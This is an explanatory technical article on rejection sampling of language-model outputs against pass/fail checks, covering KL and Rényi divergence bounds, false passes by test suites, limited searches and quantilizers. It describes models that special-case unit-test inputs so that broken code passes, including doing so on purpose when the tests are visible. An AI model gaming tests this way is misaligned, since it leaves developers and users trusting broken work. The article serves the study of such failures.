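# Rejection sampling against a pass/fail check: how much selection it applies, and which bad outputs get through

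## Drawing outputs until one passes a check

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities. It may therefore give ten different answers to the same question asked ten times, a few of them much better than the rest. Rejection sampling uses this variation by drawing outputs until one passes an automatic check. After each failure, the model starts again from the same prompt, with no record of the failed attempt.

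The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, statisticians who can't sample directly from a complicated distribution draw from a simpler one and discard some of the draws. The term is used more loosely for language models. In the recipe Lambert describes, developers score many outputs with a reward model (a second model trained to estimate how good an output is) and then train on the highest-scoring ones. A pass/fail check doesn't rank outputs, which greatly affects how much selection the procedure can apply.

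### Where developers use it

Code suits the procedure well because a computer can run it. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes two uses of such tests. A developer can resample until one program passes, or collect passing programs as examples for training a model. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) describes the second practice as widely used for code agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) lists four projects that gather their demonstrations this way, including SWE-Gym and Skywork-SWE.

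Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Marathoner*. They collected 100,000 pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit to a software project), each with at least 100 lines of new code, and restored each project to its state before the change. A model then had to write the missing feature. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if it passed all the tests that came with the original change and all the tests the project already had. The model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 such tasks in each of three harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). Zhang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the 40,820 attempts that passed.

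They write that this filter ensures that the retained attempts are correct, but that is true only if no wrong program passes the tests.

In mathematics, the usual check is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that these steps determine which outputs become training data, so their quirks affect the data too. Cai and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Seven islands each hold treasure with probability 1/5, and the problem is to find the probability that exactly four do. The answer key had the fraction 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but the checker rejected it because it wasn't written as a fraction.

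Developers also filter training data for safety. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026, *THINKSAFE*) tried to restore safe behaviour in models that had lost some of it while learning to reason. They sampled responses from the model itself, kept only those that a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as safe, and trained the original model on them. Sampling directly on harmful prompts can yield few safe responses, so before each of those prompts they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse.

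### The base policy and the gate

The *base policy*, π, is the model's distribution over outputs for a prompt before any selection. (In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a whole output.) The base policy depends on both the model and the prompt, so the instruction to refuse that *THINKSAFE* adds to harmful prompts changes it. The filter then selects among responses written with that instruction, and these may differ from the model's safe responses to the request alone. In *Marathoner*, the base policy is Kimi K3's, although the model that learns from the results is Qwen3.5-9B.

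A *gate* is a check that returns only pass or fail for an output. Unless stated otherwise, the gate is fixed and deterministic, so it gives the same output the same verdict every time, regardless of how many outputs it has already checked. A test suite on an unchanging machine comes close to this, but a language model judge may not, since it can pass a text once and fail the same text the next time.

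The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one output drawn from the base policy passes the gate. It depends on both the model and the gate, so the same tests might pass half of a strong model's programs and one in a thousand of a weak model's. The procedure needs 1/p draws on average. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) states this result for single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, but it also holds for whole outputs.

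What comes out at the end is a draw from the *conditioned policy*: the base policy restricted to passing outputs and rescaled so that the probabilities again sum to one. For an output y,

π(y | pass) = π(y) / p if y passes, and 0 if y fails.

Suppose a model can write only three outputs, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the gate fails the first. The pass rate is then 0.10, and the conditioned policy gives the other two outputs probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Both are ten times as probable as before, so the gate has left their ratio unchanged, and the second output is still one and a half times as probable as the third.

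Lipkin and colleagues treat those unchanged proportions as the mark of true conditioning, and other ways of enforcing a rule do not preserve them. One common alternative blocks rule-breaking tokens at each step as the model writes. If no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it then has no sensible way to continue. Token-by-token enforcement forces it to continue anyway, so odd sentences turn up more often than they should. Rejection sampling on whole outputs lets the model finish the word, then rejects the sentence and starts again.

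### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A standard measure of the gap between a new policy and the base policy is the *KL divergence* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). Take an output of the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's outputs:

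KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / π(y) ),

where q is the new policy and the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Suppose the base policy is a fair coin and the new policy is a coin that lands heads three times in four. The probability of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405. The probability of tails falls from 0.50 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.693. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new coin's probabilities, which is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693, or about 0.13 nats (0.19 bits). If the new coin always lands heads, its only outcome has doubled in probability, so the divergence rises to about 0.693 nats (exactly one bit). Flipping a fair coin until it lands heads, and reporting only that last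 flip, gives the same results as the always-heads coin.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. It is infinite in the other direction, from the always-heads coin to the fair one, because the fair coin produces tails and the always-heads coin gives tails a probability of zero. For a gate, the useful direction is from the base policy to the conditioned one, because every output that passes had a nonzero probability under the base policy.

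### Good outputs, bad outputs and the gate's mistakes

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not whether it has improved, so we need other terms to describe that. A *bad output* fails the real goal, whether or not it passes the gate, and every other output is good. For a program, the real goal might be to give the right result on every input that users will supply, and a test suite covers only some of those inputs.

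The *base rate of bad outputs*, b, is the probability that one output of the base policy is bad. Two numbers describe the gate's accuracy. The *true-pass rate*, t, is the probability that a good output passes, and the *false-pass rate*, f, is the probability that a bad output passes. A perfect gate has t = 1 and f = 0. Much of the literature calls t and f the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also uses those names, but its p is the probability that an output is correct, and its s is the probability that the verifier accepts an output.

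The two kinds of mistake do not occur equally often, and which one dominates depends on the check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, find that rule-based answer checkers mostly reject correct answers, as in the treasure problem. On mathematics such checkers have an average true-pass rate of 0.86 to 0.93, and on general-science questions it drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. Unit tests mostly err in the other direction and accept wrong programs. Cai and colleagues ran two checkers on the same 500 items: a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. (These counts are out of all 500 items. To get t and f from them one would also need to know how many of the 500 answers were correct.)

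The last quantity is the *bad share*, the fraction of passing outputs that are bad, and it is the one a user of the procedure cares about most. It is easy to confuse with the false-pass rate, which is the fraction of bad outputs that pass, but the two can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Gates and graded scores

A *graded score* is a number with many possible values that ranks outputs. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses both a graded score and a pass/fail check. A reward model gives each output a real-number score. A verifier, which takes more resources to run, gives 0 or 1 after comparing a mathematics answer with a key or running hidden tests on a program. The search uses the scores to help choose which outputs to verify first, and ends at the first output the verifier accepts.

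When only a score is available, the usual procedure is *best-of-n*, which *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) defines as drawing n outputs, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score. The developer fixes the number of draws in advance. In rejection sampling against a gate, the number of draws depends on chance, and the search ends at the first output that passes, even if the next one would have been better. A threshold turns any score into a gate by passing everything above it and failing everything below, but this discards the ranking among the outputs that pass.

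### A task with 10,000 programs

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 programs from a model for one coding task and runs the same test suite on each. Only 100 programs pass. Of these, 90 are correct and 10 special-case the tests, which means they recognise the test inputs and return the expected results without a working method. Among the 9,900 rejected programs, 10 are also correct, perhaps because a test required one exact wording of an error message.

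| | Pass the tests | Fail the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad programs | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The number of bad programs and the number of rejected programs are both 9,900 by coincidence. The two groups differ because the check passed the 10 special-casing programs, which are bad, and rejected the 10 unlucky correct programs.

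The numbers are invented but not unusual. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on sets of mathematics problems and found many problems that the model rarely solved. Special-casing is also a familiar fault. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, describes chains of "if" statements keyed to the exact test inputs, and suggests altering such an input slightly to see whether the program still works. A model can write such code on purpose if it can see the tests. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) lets the model open the file of test cases but holds back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the model.

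Treating the counts as the base policy's exact probabilities gives every quantity defined so far a value:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, p | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Base rate of bad outputs, b | 9,900 / 10,000 | 99% |
| True-pass rate, t | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-pass rate, f | 10 / 9,900 | about 0.1% |
| Bad share | 10 / 100 | 10% |

By most standards this is a good check. It rejects 999 of every 1,000 bad programs and passes nine of every ten correct ones. A single draw gives a correct program 1% of the time. Rejection sampling against the check takes 100 draws on average and returns a correct program 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it returns a bad program that passed the check.

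The example raises two questions. The first is how far the selection has moved the model's behaviour away from the base policy, in nats or bits. Of the figures in the table, only the 1% pass rate affects the answer. The second, more practical question is whether a developer could bring the 10% down by drawing a million samples on this task instead of ten thousand.

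## Why passing costs exactly the negative log of the pass rate

Sampling from a base policy and keeping only the outputs that pass a check gives a conditioned policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is exactly −log p, where p is the pass rate. In the running example, 1% of programs pass the test suite, so the divergence is −log 0.01, which is 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits. We call a policy's KL divergence from the base policy its *cost*.

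### The same factor for every passing output

Take one passing output, y, and ask how likely the search is to return it. The first draw is y with probability π(y). A second draw happens only if the first one fails, which has probability 1 − p, so the search returns y on the second draw with probability (1 − p) · π(y). For the third draw the figure is (1 − p)² · π(y), and so on. Adding up all the draws gives

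π(y) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π(y) / p,

which is the conditioned policy's formula. The sum assumes that the developer never gives up and that the check has no random errors.

Rejection sampling generally needs an upper bound on the ratio between an output's weight in the target distribution and its probability under the model. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* that such a bound is often hard or impossible to find. With a pass/fail check, the bound is already known because each output keeps either its full weight or none of it, so the developer can run the search without knowing the pass rate p.

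The cost now follows in four lines, where each sum runs over the passing outputs:

KL(conditioned ‖ π) = Σ π(y | pass) · log( π(y | pass) / π(y) )

= Σ π(y | pass) · log( 1/p )

= log( 1/p ) · Σ π(y | pass)

= −log p.

The second line replaces π(y | pass) inside the logarithm with π(y)/p, and π(y) cancels. This leaves log(1/p), which is the same for every output, so the third line moves it outside the sum. The probabilities left in the sum add up to one. Failing outputs contribute nothing, because the conditioned policy never produces them.

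In the running example, each passing program becomes 100 times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the check applies about 4.6 nats of selection. The factor is the same for the 90 correct programs and the 10 that special-case the tests, because the calculation doesn't depend on the programs' quality. A useless gate could scramble a program's text into a number by some fixed rule and pass the program if the number ends in 00. It would also pass about 1% of programs and apply about 4.6 nats of selection, but only about one in a hundred of the programs it passed would be correct, the same as before selection.

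If the pass rate is p, the average number of draws is 1/p, so the amount of selection, −log p, is the logarithm of the average number of draws. Halving the pass rate doubles the average number of draws and adds one bit of selection.

| Pass rate | Average draws | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.29 |
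| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 19.93 |

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, state this identity as KL(g ‖ a) = −log AR, where a is the base model, g is the conditioned policy (their "gold" model), and AR is the pass rate (their "acceptance rate"). They measured the rate on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B wrote 30 tokens, and the gate passed any text that contained the string "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, which gives a KL divergence of 6.1 nats. In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a story with a gloomy opening, and the gate passed it if a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for positive feeling. One story in 200 passed, which gives a KL divergence of 5.3 nats.

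A developer can estimate the KL divergence caused by a pass/fail check by drawing a large sample of outputs, counting the passes and taking the negative log of the pass rate. KL divergence between language models is usually harder to estimate because it requires the probability of each text under both models.

### The largest change equals the average change

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a few outputs have become far more probable. Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy half the time and otherwise returns one particular program that the base policy writes once in 10,000 draws. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 3.9 nats, less than the 4.6 nats from rejection sampling against the test suite, yet that program has become 5,000 times as probable.

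The *Rényi divergences*, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, are a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to the largest ratios. Each has an order, α, and a higher order gives large ratios more weight:

D_α(q ‖ π) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ q(y)^α · π(y)^(1 − α).

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its values approach the KL divergence as α approaches 1, so KL is taken as the order-1 case. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the coin that lands heads three times in four, compared with a fair one, the values at orders 1, 2 and infinity are 0.13, 0.22 and 0.41 nats.

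For a pass/fail check, the Rényi divergences of all orders are equal. Substituting π(y)/p for q(y) turns the sum over passing outputs into p^(−α) · Σ π(y). The passing outputs have total probability p under the base policy, so this equals p^(1 − α). Its logarithm is (1 − α) · log p, and dividing by α − 1 gives −log p, which doesn't depend on α. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives this as its first example.

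A gate with pass rate p therefore makes no output, and no group of outputs, more than 1/p times as probable. A KL figure alone could not guarantee this. If one in a million draws from the base policy is a program that deletes the user's files, selection at a pass rate of 1% can raise that rate to at most one in 10,000.

The divergence in the opposite direction, from the conditioned policy to the base policy, is infinite because the conditioned policy gives failing outputs zero probability. The same was true of the always-heads coin. In the running example 99% of outputs fail, but the divergence would be infinite even if the only failing output had a probability of one in a billion under the base policy.

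The asymmetry shows up when someone sees a single program and has to guess which of the two policies wrote it. A failing program must have come from the base policy, because the conditioned policy can't produce one. A passing program is 100 times as likely under the conditioned policy as under the base policy, which is good evidence but not proof. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that standard language models give every possible text some probability, however small, so the divergence from the conditioned policy to any such model is infinite. Developers therefore can't train a model by minimising it.

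### No policy that always passes costs less

Rejection sampling is one way to produce outputs that always pass. A developer could also store one passing program and return it every time, or train a model to write only a certain kind of passing program. None of these alternatives can apply less selection than rejection sampling does.

Let q be any policy that produces only passing outputs. Its ratio to the base policy splits into two factors:

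q(y) / π(y) = [ q(y) / π(y | pass) ] · [ π(y | pass) / π(y) ].

The second factor is 1/p for every passing output. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over q's outputs gives

KL(q ‖ π) = −log p + KL(q ‖ conditioned).

A KL divergence is never negative because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If c(y) is the conditioned policy's probability of y, then −KL(q ‖ c) is the average of log( c(y)/q(y) ) over q's outputs, which is at most the average of c(y)/q(y) − 1. That average is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So q's KL divergence from the unconditioned policy is at least −log p, with equality only if q is the conditioned policy.

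We can treat the 10,000 programs in the running example as different outputs, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. All the policies below pass the tests every time.

| What the policy returns | −log p | KL from the conditioned policy | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 100 passing programs | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Only the 90 correct ones | 4.61 | 0.11 | 4.71 |
| Only the 10 that special-case the tests | 4.61 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
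| The same passing program every time | 4.61 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

Removing the special-casing programs would take only another 0.11 nats of selection, but the developer has no way to identify them because all 100 programs get the same test result.

Dymetman makes a related point about training. If the only aim is to pass, all four policies in the table are equally good. In his example, a base policy has five outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. The conditioned policy diverges from the base policy by 0.69 nats, and a policy that always returns the first output diverges by 2.30, yet both pass every time. A preference for staying near the base policy therefore favours the conditioned policy.

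Kim and colleagues describe a sampler whose texts always pass, but which departs further from the model than rejection sampling does. It lets Gemma-2B write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" hasn't appeared by then, adds it as the thirtieth. Most of the texts therefore end in a word that was very improbable at that point. If the word is about equally likely at each of the 30 positions, its chance of coming last is 0.0023/30, or about 1 in 13,000. By this rough calculation from their figures, forcing it there produces a KL divergence from Gemma-2B of at least the natural log of 13,000, about 9.5 nats. Rejection sampling produces only 6.1 nats because it selects texts in which the word came up naturally.

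Information theorists call the conditioned policy the *information projection* of the base policy onto the set of policies that always pass, an idea Dymetman credits to Imre Csiszár's work of 1975. Picture a lamp hanging above a floor. The nearest spot on the floor is directly below the lamp. For any other spot, Pythagoras' theorem says that the squared distance from the lamp is the lamp's squared height plus the squared distance along the floor from the nearest spot. The lamp corresponds to the base policy, the floor to the set of policies that always pass, and the nearest spot to the conditioned policy. KL divergence corresponds to squared distance, which is why the two terms in the formula add. Van Erven and Harremoës prove a more general version in which the total can be larger than the sum of the two parts, though for a gate they are equal.

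All this applies only to policies that *always* pass. A policy that sometimes fails can cost less. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also covers this case and finds that the cheapest policy with a given pass rate raises every passing output by one common factor. (It lowers every failing output by another.) If r is the new pass rate, the cost is

r · log( r/p ) + (1 − r) · log( (1 − r)/(1 − p) ).

In the running example, a policy that passes half the time needs at least 1.6 nats of selection. That minimum rises to 3.8 nats for passing 90% of the time, 4.5 for 99%, and its highest value, 4.6, for 100%.

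### When conditioning brings a model closer to a target

The decomposition has another use if q is a distribution that a developer would like the model to match. Rearranged, it reads

KL(q ‖ π) − KL(q ‖ conditioned) = −log p.

Conditioning on the gate therefore brings the model closer to q by exactly −log p, provided that everything q produces passes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu et al., 2025) uses this result to correct a flaw in how models split text into tokens. The same text can be split in many ways, such as "the" or "t" followed by "he", but the training data contains only one standard split for each text. Models still give some probability to the others. Because the true data always uses the standard split, conditioning on that split is certain to help, and the improvement is larger when the model produces standard splits less often.

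Few gates meet that condition as neatly. In the running example, the tests reject 10 of the 100 correct programs. A target that includes all 100 is 4.6 nats from the base policy but infinitely far from the conditioned policy, which never produces the 10 rejected programs. A target that includes only the 90 correct programs that pass is 4.71 nats from the base policy and 0.11 nats from the conditioned one. The improvement is 4.6 nats, which matches the formula.

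### Raising the pass rate by changing the model

Drawing 435 texts to get one with the word "amazing" is slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate the conditioned policy and ran rejection sampling on that model instead. The pass rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, so getting one passing text took between two and three draws on average. On the story task, the pass rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

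Training has made most of the change that rejection made before, so rejection now moves the texts only −log 0.416, or 0.9 nats, from the trained model. The final texts still always contain "amazing", so by the minimum-distance result they are at least 6.1 nats from the original Gemma-2B.

The result also differs slightly from rejection sampling from the original model. Kim and colleagues split the gap between the trained model and the original conditioned policy into two parts. Rejection removes the part equal to −log of the trained model's pass rate. The other part remains because the trained model writes the passing texts in slightly different proportions from the original. They measured this remaining part at 0.63 nats, compared with 6.06 nats for the sampler that forces "amazing" into last place.

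They also tried asking for the word in the prompt. This raised the pass rate without any training, but the word then tended to appear near the start, and the texts were more alike. A developer who adds an instruction to get more passes, as in *THINKSAFE*, faces the same issue. The pass rate under the new prompt gives the distance from the model with the instruction, but not how far the instruction moved the model.

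### Averaging over many prompts

Developers usually filter outputs for thousands of prompts, and each prompt x has its own pass rate, p(x). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write machine-checked proofs. It defines a separate conditioned policy for each prompt and averages the training objective over the prompts. The average amount of selection across prompts depends on what the developer does after a failure.

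Suppose that half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 0.5, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.0001. One procedure is to resample on each prompt until an output passes. This applies 0.69 nats of selection on an easy prompt and 9.21 on a hard one, so the average, which is the mean of −log p(x), is 4.95 nats.

In the other procedure, the developer picks a prompt at random and draws one output. If the output fails, the developer discards both and picks a prompt at random again. The gate therefore selects among prompt-output pairs, and the earlier derivation applies to those pairs. Their pass rate is the mean of the two rates, about 0.25, so the amount of selection is −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

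The mean of −log p(x) is never smaller than −log of the mean pass rate, because the mean of the logs is the log of the geometric mean, and a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same pass rate. Here the geometric mean of the pass rates is about 0.007, far below their arithmetic mean of 0.25.

Discarding prompts applies less selection because it keeps almost no hard ones. Half of the original prompts were hard, but only about one in 5,000 of the passing pairs contains a hard prompt. Half of the 1.39 nats comes from this change in the mix of prompts, and the other half from the change in the answers. The difference in compute is even larger. Resampling within each prompt takes about 5,000 draws per passing output on average, while discarding prompts takes four.

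Real datasets often end up somewhere between the two, because developers try each prompt a fixed number of times and drop it if nothing passes. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of mathematics solutions built by rejection sampling. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but more than half of those problems were missing from the filtered set, and the rest accounted for only 10.5% of its solutions. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) tries to correct this by giving unsolved problems more attempts in each round, for example 2, then 10, then 100. That comes closer to resampling within each prompt, but a problem with a pass rate of 0.0001 would still have only about a 1% chance of being solved within those 112 attempts.

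A developer who reports only an overall pass rate of 25% has therefore given a lower limit on the average amount of selection that resampling applies within each prompt. The true average could be much higher, and a few very hard prompts can account for most of it. If one prompt has a pass rate of zero, resampling on that prompt never ends and the average is infinite, though the overall pass rate may hardly change.

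## Why more attempts stop adding selection pressure

The −log p result assumes that the search runs until something passes, but developers usually set a limit. Suppose a developer allows at most n attempts and, if they all fail, returns the last one anyway. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the returned output passes with probability

a = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the running example's pass rate of 1%, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one passing program. A hundred attempts, the average a search needs, have only a 63% chance.

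### The ceiling on a limited search

The returned output passes with probability a instead of p. The search doesn't change the proportions among passing outputs, so each one becomes a/p times as probable as before. Failing outputs also keep their proportions, and each becomes (1 − a)/(1 − p) times as probable. Averaging the logarithms of these two factors gives

KL = a · log( a/p ) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − p) ).

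This is the earlier formula for the lowest-divergence policy at a given pass rate, with a in place of r. It holds only if the developer chooses the failing output without looking at it. Returning the shortest failing program, for example, would change the proportions among failing outputs and increase the divergence.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing | Factor for each passing output | KL in nats |
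|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.4 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 95.1 | 4.18 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 100.0 | 4.60 |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% | 100.0 | 4.61 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 2.1 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds less than a thousandth of a nat, because the extra attempts only matter if the first 1,000 all fail, which happens in about one search in 23,000. As the number of attempts grows, the divergence approaches but never exceeds −log p, the gate's *selection ceiling*.

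A developer could keep drawing after the first pass, but the gate does not distinguish between passing programs. A million draws in the running example would yield about 10,000 passing programs instead of 100. About 1,000 of them would special-case the tests, so a program picked from the larger set is no more likely to be correct.

### Returning nothing after a failed search

Another option is to return nothing if every attempt fails, as developers do when they drop unsolved problems from a training set. The returned answers then follow the conditioned policy exactly, whatever the limit on attempts. The sum over draws used to derive that policy now stops after n terms, so the search returns a passing output y with probability π(y) · a/p. Dividing by a, the probability that the search returns any answer, gives π(y)/p, which is the conditioned policy's probability for y.

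Even a single attempt therefore gives answers that are 4.6 nats from the base policy, but it gives them for only 1% of requests. Raising the limit increases the number of requests that get an answer and leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. (The 4.6 nats covers the answers alone. The base policy never returns nothing, so counting an empty reply as an output would make the divergence infinite.)

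It follows that a program found on the 500th attempt has been through no more selection than one found on the first. The number of attempts is still useful as an average. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show how to estimate the divergence from it. If the first pass comes on draw M, the developer computes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

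which is zero if M is 1. The average of this sum over many searches is exactly −log p. The term 1/i appears only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^i, and adding up (1 − p)^i / i over all i is the standard series for −log p. A search that ends on the first draw gives an estimate of 0 and one that ends on the hundredth gives 5.2, although the true figure is 4.6 for both.

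### The coin example

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the ceiling with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Drawing n outputs and keeping the best returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence from the base policy is

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(x) = −x · log x − (1 − x) · log(1 − x).

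This is the formula for a limited search with p = 1/2. With two draws, the better output comes up three times in four and the divergence is 0.13 nats, the same as for the biased coin in the first section. With ten draws the divergence is 0.685 nats, and for any number of draws it never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 nats.

Many earlier papers give the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for ten draws and grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound. The bound is far too high for the coin because most of the draws tie.

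### What the limit means for rare outputs

A developer who worries about one rare and dangerous kind of output can use a stronger guarantee than the ceiling on KL divergence. As the Rényi divergences showed, a gate makes no group of outputs more than 1/p times as probable. There is also a direct proof. Let S be any set of outputs. An output can't both belong to S and pass more often than it belongs to S, so

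P(S | pass) = P(S and pass) / p ≤ π(S) / p.

The two sides are equal only if every output in S passes. Limiting the search to n attempts gives a second bound, because the chance that at least one of n draws falls in S is at most n · π(S). So for each request, the search can multiply the probability of S by at most n or 1/p, whichever is smaller.

In the earlier example, selection at a pass rate of 1% could raise a file-deleting program from one in a million draws to one in 10,000 at most. Now suppose the developer knows only that some new policy is within 4.6 nats of the base policy. That policy could write the file-deleting program 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the base policy:

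0.38 · log( 0.38 / 0.000001 ) + 0.62 · log( 0.62 / 0.999999 )

= 0.38 × 12.848 − 0.62 × 0.478

= 4.882 − 0.296

= 4.586 nats.

This is just under the limit of 4.605 nats, yet the policy deletes files 3,800 times as often as the gate could allow. The program has become 380,000 times as probable, but the logarithm of that factor is only 12.8 nats, and the policy's ordinary outputs bring the average down.

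For the same reason, making the dangerous program rarer in the base policy helps much less under a KL limit than it does with the gate. If the base policy wrote the program once in a trillion draws, a policy within 4.6 nats of it could still write the program 18% of the time. With the gate, the program would make up at most one in 10 billion of the outputs that pass.

The next table repeats the comparison for other pass rates. In each row, the KL limit equals the gate's ceiling, and the dangerous output has a base probability of one in a million.

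| Pass rate | KL in nats | Highest probability under the gate | Highest probability under the KL limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 1% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of limit also differ in how many draws are needed to reproduce a policy by sampling. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study how many draws from one distribution are enough to imitate another. If no outcome is more than M times as probable under the target as under the distribution being sampled, the chance that rejection sampling accepts none of n draws is at most e^(−n/M). With M = 100, 461 draws bring that chance below 1%.

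If only the KL is limited, the number of draws guaranteed to be enough to imitate a policy grows roughly as exp(KL/ε), where ε is the largest error the developer will accept in the probability of any event. For 4.6 nats and an error of 0.1, the worst case is about 10^20 draws, ignoring constants. The file-deleting policy is easier to imitate, but a developer sampling from the base policy would still need about 480,000 draws for a 38% chance of seeing one such program. A search against the test suite takes 100 draws on average, so it can't find rare programs nearly as often.

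### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers reached the same kind of bound while working on a different problem. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent is dangerous if its utility function leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her 2016 workshop paper, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

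Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, while a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1% and its expected harm is at most 100 times as high.

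Picking from the top 10% makes each of those actions ten times as probable and every other action impossible. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. No probability grows more than tenfold and no harm is negative, so expected harm can't grow more than tenfold, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

The same steps work for a gate. If h(y) is the harm that output y does, and is never negative, then

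Σ π(y | pass) · h(y) ≤ (1/p) · Σ π(y) · h(y).

If the base policy's programs do one cent of damage each on average, those that pass the test suite do at most one dollar each on average. The bound on rare outputs is the special case where h is 1 for outputs in S and 0 for all others.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this constraint. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why. If a strategy makes any action more than ten times as probable, all the harm might lie in that one action, and expected harm would then grow more than tenfold. So a strategy that guarantees at most a tenfold increase in expected harm, wherever the harm lies, can't make any action more than ten times as probable. Within that limit, a strategy gets the most utility by making the best actions ten times as probable until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer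 does.

In rejection sampling, the conditioned policy is the only policy that always passes without making any output more than 1/p times as probable as under the base policy. The passing outputs have a total base probability of p, so under that limit their total reaches one only if each becomes exactly 1/p times as probable.

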